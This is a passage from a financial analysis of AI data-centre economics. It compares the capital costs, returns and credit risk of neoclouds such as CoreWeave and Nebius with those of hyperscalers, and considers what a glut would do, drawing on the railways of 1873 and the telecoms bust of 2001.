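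The last row also shows that a neocloud needs a higher operating margin than a hyperscaler to satisfy its investors, but CoreWeave and Nebius have much lower margins.

The real difference in the cost of capital is often smaller than six points. Meta can borrow at 5.85%, but its shareholders expect a higher return, so a hyperscaler's overall cost of capital is above 6%. CoreWeave's was estimated earlier at 8.3% if the customer is as safe as Meta and 11.7% if it is weaker. With a safe customer, CoreWeave would need $10.3 billion a year from the site, while a hyperscaler whose capital costs 8% would need about $10.2 billion. But CoreWeave's lower rate depends on Meta's credit, and Meta can ask for a lower rent in exchange.

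Prepayments reduce the difference further. Nebius expects customers to prepay about $10 billion in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027. 金融界 reported that prepayments on its newest contracts cover more than 100% of the related capital spending, compared with 50–60% in the second quarter. Nebius pays no interest on this money, although it may have charged customers less in return. Partly because of prepayments, Oracle's operations also generated a record $23 billion of cash between June and August. That covered most of its $28.5 billion of capital spending and left free cash flow at about minus $5.5 billion.

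### Estimating return on invested capital

Estimating AWS's return on invested capital takes some guesswork. Amazon gives AWS's assets only in its annual report, and it has spent about $173 billion since the last one.

Depreciation gives a rough estimate of the current figure. If AWS's depreciation is still 19% of revenue, as it was in early 2026, it comes to about $35 billion a year. If its equipment had a six-year accounting life, the example site would have $5.75 billion of annual depreciation on $45 billion of assets. At the same ratio, AWS's assets in use cost about $270 billion. If three-quarters of that cost has not yet been depreciated, their book value is about $205 billion.

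AWS's third-quarter operating profit comes to $71 billion at an annual rate, or $57 billion after an assumed 20% tax. That is a return of about 28% on the assets in use. Including the roughly $110 billion of unfinished buildings and uninstalled servers estimated earlier for Amazon in the asset base lowers the return to about 18%. The true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, but it is probably well above AWS's cost of capital.

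AWS's return on assets in use has fallen since early 2024. Its operating margin was about 38% in the first quarters of both 2024 and 2026, but depreciation rose from 11% of revenue to 19%. Operating profit per dollar of depreciation therefore fell from about $3.45 to $2.00, which suggests a fall in the return of about two-fifths. Some of that fall comes from AWS owning more short-lived chips, which add more depreciation per dollar spent than buildings do.

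Early 2024 is also a high starting point. AWS's margin had been only about 27% in 2023, and Amazon had just lengthened the accounting life of its servers. The return probably rose between 2023 and 2024 and has fallen since.

AWS's newer investments seem to earn a lower return than its older ones. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, which is about $20 billion a year after tax. That equals 18% of Amazon's capex in the twelve months to September 2025, or 10% in the following twelve months. The 18% figure assumes that new sites take about a year to earn anything. Both figures understate the return somewhat, because Amazon's capex also includes warehouses and replacements for old servers.

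CoreWeave's return is far lower. Its annualized operating profit in the third quarter was $828 million, a pre-tax return of 1.8% on its $46.9 billion of debt. The return on all its capital is lower still, because that includes shareholders' money too. Even if half the debt had paid for sites that aren't open yet, the return on the rest would be only 3.5%.

The next table compares CoreWeave's operating profit with its interest in the third quarter of three successive years. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CoreWeave (2025).

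| Third quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Net interest | Operating profit per $1 of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $584 million | $117 million | 20% | $104 million | $1.12 |
| 2025 | $1,365 million | $52 million | 4% | $311 million | $0.17 |
| 2026 | $3,661 million | $207 million | 6% | $846 million | $0.24 |

If CoreWeave's borrowing cost about 10% throughout, these ratios imply that its return on borrowed money fell from about 11% in 2024 to 2% in 2025 and has barely recovered since. The company grew more than sixfold in those two years, so many of its sites were new in both 2025 and 2026.

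CoreWeave's growth by the end of the year should raise its operating profit, but probably not enough to cover its interest. If it reaches its revenue forecast and again keeps 24 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as operating profit, that profit would rise to about $2.2 billion a year, half of what it expects to pay in interest.

These low returns don't necessarily mean CoreWeave's contracts are bad. Even a contract on track for the return in the teens that SemiAnalysis estimates can look poor in its first year. But that estimate is for a contract that goes to plan, while CoreWeave's accounts also include late sites, head-office costs and capacity it sold too cheaply.

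### Why hyperscalers rent from neoclouds

Microsoft and Meta are among the neoclouds' most important customers, even though both build their own data centres. In 2025 Microsoft signed a contract with Nebius worth $17 billion to $19 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025). Nebius (2025) announced a contract with Meta worth about $3 billion over five years. Meta's business with CoreWeave is larger, since its CoreWeave contracts reportedly back one loan of $8.5 billion and are due to back another of about $4.5 billion.

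Renting from a neocloud is often quicker than building a site because the neocloud already has power. In an example from Cape Fear Advisors, AWS asked a Mississippi utility in April 2023 to supply two campuses within about 20 months, when large transformers took up to 48 months to arrive. The state passed a law that saved about 12 months, which left an expected delay of 16 months. Amazon's first buildings there opened in summer 2025, six to eight months after its target, so the actual delay seems to have been shorter.

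Suppose a gigawatt of capacity would let Meta do work worth $20 billion a year. With capital at 6%, its own site would cost $9.6 billion a year, while renting at Nscale's average price would cost $13.5 billion. Over five years, renting would cost $19.5 billion more. Each year spent waiting for its own site would cost Meta $10.4 billion, the value of the work minus the cost of the site, so renting is worthwhile only if the site would open almost two years later than the rented capacity. If the work is worth $50 billion a year, a six-month delay is enough to justify renting.

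Some rentals cost a hyperscaler hardly more than owning would. Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million per megawatt a year, almost exactly what owning the example site would cost at 6%. IREN's lenders and shareholders bear the risk that construction costs more than planned, and Microsoft gets the capacity without finding a site. Microsoft can demand a price this low because its contract is so valuable to a neocloud's lenders.

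Renting can also keep spending out of capex. When Meta rents from CoreWeave, the chips usually appear in CoreWeave's capex, and Meta records the rent as an expense over the life of the contract. Investors who watch Meta's capex would miss this spending. A five-year contract for specific machines may instead count as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in its capex, but the company owes the money in either case.

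Renting also commits the hyperscaler for less time. A five-year contract ends when the chips are old, whereas a company that builds or leases its own data centre has to fill it for 15 years or more. If demand falls after 2030, Microsoft can let its neocloud contracts expire before it closes any of its own sites.

### A lasting place or overflow work

In July 2026, investors sold shares in CoreWeave and Nebius after news that Meta might rent out computing capacity, because they feared a glut. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought the investors were wrong. Meta had signed nearly 10 gigawatts of deals since early 2024, and other companies were supplying most of its new capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues expected Meta to keep relying on other companies, which would add greatly to the backlogs of CoreWeave and Nebius. They thought Meta's own uses for the capacity were valuable enough that it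 could easily afford to pay a neocloud's margin to grow faster.

Neoclouds also control buildings with power connections, which stay scarce after the first set of chips wears out and can take new chips every five years. CoreWeave has more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract. Smaller AI companies and software firms don't build data centres, so they will still need to rent computing capacity. Neoclouds can offer them cheaper machines than the hyperscalers do, and frontier labs may also prefer a supplier that doesn't sell competing models.

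Demand in 2026 supported this case. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in August that prices for its newest chips were at record highs and that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). Nebius has signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of the third quarter, for longer periods and at higher prices than before. It expects 2027 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, about four times its 2026 revenue, and expects to break even before tax by the end of 2027.

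Cape Fear Advisors argues the opposite, that neoclouds exist for two temporary reasons. Buyers need somewhere to run their work while they finish their own data centers, and Nvidia needs somewhere to put its chips. When Amazon's Mississippi data centers opened, Amazon filled them with its own chips, so it needed neither a neocloud nor Nvidia for that capacity. A business that exists because of a shortage should be most profitable while the shortage lasts, but CoreWeave was still losing money.

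Start-up costs can cause losses at a company that is growing quickly, so that last point is weaker than it looks. The argument about buildings is harder to answer. Microsoft and Amazon both plan to roughly double their capacity in two years. If demand grows more slowly than that, they will fill their own sites first, because they have to pay for those sites whether or not they use them.

Take-or-pay contracts prevent the hyperscalers from withdrawing all at once. If Microsoft and Meta stopped signing new contracts, CoreWeave and Nebius would still receive payments from them for several years, provided they delivered the capacity. New orders would fall first. The effect would probably reach the buildings CoreWeave holds on long leases in the early 2030s, when they will need new chips and new customers.

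The contracts that make neoclouds cheapest to finance are also the ones customers are most likely to let lapse. Meta is a very safe payer but can build its own computing capacity, whereas a software firm that rents a few hundred chips is less certain to pay but has fewer alternatives.

Nebius will test both arguments on a large scale in 2027, when it plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion. It expects prepayments and loans secured on contracts with highly rated customers to cover 75% to 85% of this, leaving roughly $6 billion to $11 billion to fund from other sources. Its shares fell about 10% in premarket trading on the day it announced the plan, though it had also said its 2026 revenue would be at the low end of its forecast.

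## Testing the business against weaker demand

AI capacity was still scarce in late 2026, so nobody has yet seen how these businesses would cope with a surplus. One could develop even while demand is growing, if supply grows faster. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, because companies installed more chips and each new chip did more work. If every machine had been busy at the start of that year and use had then only tripled, about a third of the capacity would have been idle by the end.

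### Who would lose money first

A slump would probably reach sellers in stages, because their customers have committed for different lengths of time.

| Stage | Who loses first | Published signs | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot prices fall | Sellers that rent by the hour or month | Daily rental indexes, unsold machines | Mixed |
| Contracts renew for less | Owners whose contracts are ending | Prices of one- and two-year contracts, revenue per megawatt | Prices still rising |
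| Large customers renegotiate or default | Sellers that depend on one lab | Unpaid bills, cancellable prepayments, notices of delay | Some notices of delay, but OpenAI was still paying Microsoft |
| Lenders take losses | Holders of neoclouds' unsecured bonds | Bond yields, cost of default insurance, loan sales | Severe stress at CoreWeave |

Spot prices are the easiest to follow. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks what customers pay for tokens each day. The firm also publishes daily rental indexes for the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300, and a forward curve that estimates future rents. An early fall in rents would mostly reduce very high profits. If the example one-gigawatt site sold 90% of its capacity, rents could drop about 70% from late November's B300 price of $10.85 an hour before the site failed to cover its costs.

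Lower renewal prices would do more damage. Suppose the owner of the example site has a three-year contract at $12 billion a year, and the next customer pays half as much for the chips' last two years. The return falls from about 13% to just under 7%. Backlog doesn't reflect this risk because it excludes renewals. A better indicator of renewal prices is the price of new fixed-term contracts, which EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) lists alongside spot prices. Between May and November, B200 rents rose twice as much on the spot market as on two-year contracts, which suggests that buyers and sellers already expected the shortage to ease.

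A customer in trouble would probably ask for a lower rent before it defaulted, and the seller might have to agree. Suppose a lab has two years left on a contract at $13.5 million per megawatt a year, new customers pay only $8 million, and replacing the lab takes six months. If the lab leaves, the seller collects $12 million per megawatt over the two years, or $6 million a year. Any offer above $6 million a year would beat letting the lab go, unless the seller could recover the lost rent in court. So in a slump, a take-or-pay contract with a weak customer can be worth less than the market rent.

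Strong customers may also be able to cancel if a site is late, and they have more reason to do so once rents elsewhere are lower. In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Microsoft had also disclosed that some suppliers were delivering capacity late. IREN, a neocloud that serves Microsoft, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI revenue into 2027.

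Lenders lose money only if the rent, the borrower's other income and the value of the chips together don't cover the debt. The owner of the $100 machine with a $90 loan still owes about $40 after three years. If the customer then leaves and the lenders rent the machine out at half the old price, they collect $25 over its remaining two years.

Lenders who take over a cluster also need to be able to run it. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) examines a $5 billion debt deal that xAI signed in 2025. The deal lets lenders take over the Colossus site and rent it out if xAI defaults. McNulty argues that a cluster's value depends heavily on the engineers who keep it working, since about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year. The lenders would need to keep those engineers and find customers while other owners were trying to do the same.

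#### Credit has weakened before rents

In autumn 2026 the warning signs came in a different order. By mid-October the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds was above 16%, and insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $10 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). That price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. Yet CoreWeave's machines were still in demand, and the rents it charged were high.

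The 63% figure is inferred from the price of default insurance, and it fits an assumption that lenders would lose half their money in a default. If they expected to lose all of it, the same price would imply about a 40% chance of default. Insurance sellers also charge for taking the risk, so the true odds are probably lower than either figure. CoreWeave's management replied that its backlog, then $104 billion, covered its debt commitments, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). But part of that backlog depends on CoreWeave delivering capacity that it still has to finance.

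Banks have begun to reduce their exposure too. The Financial Times reported in November that lenders were selling debt tied to data centres and chips, according to *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (Techkoll, 2026). They were selling partly because public opposition threatened to stop large projects, a risk that has little to do with demand for computing. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the sale of about a dozen data-centre loans, a tiny sum next to what the industry has borrowed. One of the loans was tied to a site where Oracle had given notice of events outside its control.

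A neocloud could therefore fail even with all its chips rented, if lenders stop refinancing its debt or funding the sites it has promised to open. That risk would not show up in rental prices, so investors in neoclouds need to track credit and rental prices separately.

### How far Microsoft can slow down

On Microsoft's July 2026 call, the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Amy Hood answered that if demand changed, "you just slow down", because Microsoft can order short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, relatively late. These assets made up roughly two-thirds of its $41 billion of capex in the June quarter. Microsoft could also postpone construction, fill finished buildings more gradually and use spare capacity for its own products. And its customers are spread across many countries and industries.

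The annual report that Microsoft (2026) filed the same day gives the payments it had already committed to make.

| Commitments at 30 June 2026 | Due by June 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $169.0 billion | $25.1 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Construction | $29.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Leases | $32.4 billion | $411.1 billion | $443.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$231.3 billion** | **$440.9 billion** | **$672.1 billion** |

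For the first year, the table contradicts Hood. The purchases due by June 2027 total almost as much as the $175 billion of capex Microsoft planned for calendar 2026. The filing has a single line for all purchases, so the total probably includes electricity and other goods. But Microsoft also spent much more cash in the year to June to help secure components, which suggests the shortage had forced it to commit earlier than usual. Suppliers might let such a large customer pay to postpone some orders.

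Her argument is much stronger after June 2027, because only $25 billion of purchases falls due after that date. Microsoft could therefore stop ordering most chips about a year after demand weakened. If it was still spending $175 billion a year, cutting the two-thirds that goes to short-lived assets would save about $117 billion a year. That would protect its cash but wouldn't recover the cost of chips already installed, which would keep adding depreciation for up to six years.

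Leases are the hardest commitments to escape. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) appeared the day after Hood called spending on land and buildings "quite flexible". Microsoft can delay its own construction, but once a landlord hands over a finished building, Microsoft must pay rent whether or not it installs any chips. It might escape some leases if the landlord fails to meet certain conditions, though BTW Media notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much of the total is conditional.

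*Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) calculates from company filings that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together have about $1.3 trillion of leases that haven't started. Meta's total grew 27.5% in one quarter and Alphabet's 53.2%. These totals are less alarming than they look because they add up many years of rent without discounting it. Spread evenly over 15 years, $1.3 trillion is about $87 billion a year across the five companies, four of which planned about $740 billion of capex for 2026 alone. Tenants start paying only when the landlord delivers the building, and some of Meta's leases don't begin until 2036.

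Hood's argument is harder to apply to other sellers. Alphabet's purchase commitments are more than four and a half times its 2026 capex, though not all of them are for data centres. Oracle and the neoclouds also have long leases, and they have far less cash from other businesses to cover the rent if they stopped adding chips.

Her point about varied customers is weaker for future revenue than for current revenue, because OpenAI accounts for a large share of the backlog. Like Meta's hedge, using spare capacity for Copilot would help much less if businesses in general wanted less AI.

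### Cheaper AI and the need for capacity

AI of a given quality is becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold. Estimates also vary with the task. Erol and colleagues, whom that paper cites, found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one math test and just over threefold on another.

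If customers kept running only the same tasks, falls like these would soon leave data centres idle. A task that cost a company $100 last year would cost less than $8 today. The company might not need the cloud at all, because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A seller whose five-year plan assumes customers will keep doing the same tasks in the same way would be in serious trouble.

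But a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean a 13-fold fall in chip-hours. Part of the price drop comes from lower profit margins and from newer chips that do more work per hour. Customers also move to better models, which often use far more computing, and start using AI for work that used to cost too much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

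The frontier labs' purchases fit that pattern so far. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the price of a given quality of AI has fallen sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures are imperfect evidence of users' demand, since labs also buy computing for research, pay part of the bill with investors' money and have faced higher rents.

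Monthly figures on what customers pay for tokens are more relevant. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026 while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, after growing 40% in October. Part of the fall in the average price came from customers using more of the cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, so it overstates how much any one model's price fell.

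By contrast, neoclouds' rents rose that month, by 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200. A company that rents chips to generate tokens can absorb higher rents and lower token prices only if it gets many more tokens from each chip-hour. If efficiency stops improving that quickly, either token prices have to stop falling or rents have to come down.

On balance, chips were still scarce at the end of 2026. An Epoch AI overview updated on 18 November describes demand as still exceeding supply, though The Information reported unsold servers by the end of the month. As AI has become cheaper, its use has grown enough to fill the chips installed so far. Whether use will grow enough to fill two or three times as many depends on customers finding valuable new work for AI each year, and sellers can secure that demand only for as long as customers are willing to commit by contract.

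### The November rule on Chinese customers

Government policy can also remove customers. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule closes a gap in older export controls. In May, BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, had already told exporters to seek licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. But a data-centre owner from another country could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese lab over the internet. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to end this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

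The sellers most affected are those outside the United States that rent large clusters to Chinese AI companies, and American clouds that do so from overseas sites. Because the licence requirement covers the chips in a data centre, one large Chinese customer could complicate buying chips for the seller's other customers there. A seller that has already installed chips for such a customer may have to find another customer at short notice, which its lenders probably didn't plan for.

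Most of the revenue discussed so far isn't directly at risk, because the customers behind the largest contracts are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, none of which is Chinese. AWS offers the Chinese model Kimi to its customers, but that is different from supplying computing power to Moonshot, the lab that makes it.

The rule would indirectly push down rents if Chinese labs gave up a lot of capacity at once, because the owners of that capacity would offer it to other customers. During a shortage, those customers would probably take it quickly. In a glut, the rule would remove some of the few remaining buyers, and sellers couldn't win them back by cutting prices.

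### Railways in 1873 and telecoms in 2001

In his July answer to Moerdler's question, Satya Nadella said that people in the industry were reading about 1873 and that a company had to "run an efficient railroad". American railways and the telecoms companies of around 2001 also borrowed heavily to build ahead of demand.

In September 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railway it was financing across thinly settled country. Its collapse set off a panic, and many other railways defaulted. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, and its bondholders had to exchange their bonds for shares. The reorganised company reached the Pacific in 1883. Farmers, settlers and merchants used the line for decades, but the investors who paid for the first stretches of track got little of the benefit.

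The telecoms investors of the late 1990s were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but laid far more fibre than customers could use at the time. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002. Its shareholders lost everything and its lenders lost most of their money. In 2003 a Singapore company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, and in 2011 the carrier Level 3 agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, including debt. Cheap fibre also helped the companies that later delivered video and cloud services. Equipment makers such as Lucent also suffered, because they had lent customers the money to buy their products. CoreWeave's suppliers are taking a similar risk by giving it credit.

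In both cases the first shareholders and unsecured lenders lost the most, while users and the investors who bought the assets cheaply gained. This supports the view that AI could prove very useful even as many of the companies renting out chips for it lose money.

The comparison fails because AI chips lose their value much sooner than fibre. Fibre that lay unused in 2002 could still carry films in 2012, but an AI chip left idle for ten years would be almost worthless, so a second owner would have to find customers quickly. Suppose an investor takes over the example site's equipment after two years, and the site then earns $6 billion a year, half the $12 billion assumed earlier. After running costs and a fair rent for the building, about $3 billion a year remains for three years. To earn 10%, the investor could pay only about $7.6 billion for equipment that cost $30 billion.

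The buildings and power connections are more like railway track and fibre, because after five years they still have three-quarters of their useful life left. They make up a third of the example site's cost. In a long slump, these are the assets a patient buyer would want, but they often belong to a landlord rather than the company that bought the chips.

Owners can shrink a glut by not replacing chips as they wear out, but this would take longer than a five-year chip life suggests, because most of the chips are new. If companies doubled their purchases every year for five years and then stopped, only about 3% of the chips would wear out in the first year, and more than half would still be available for rent after four years.
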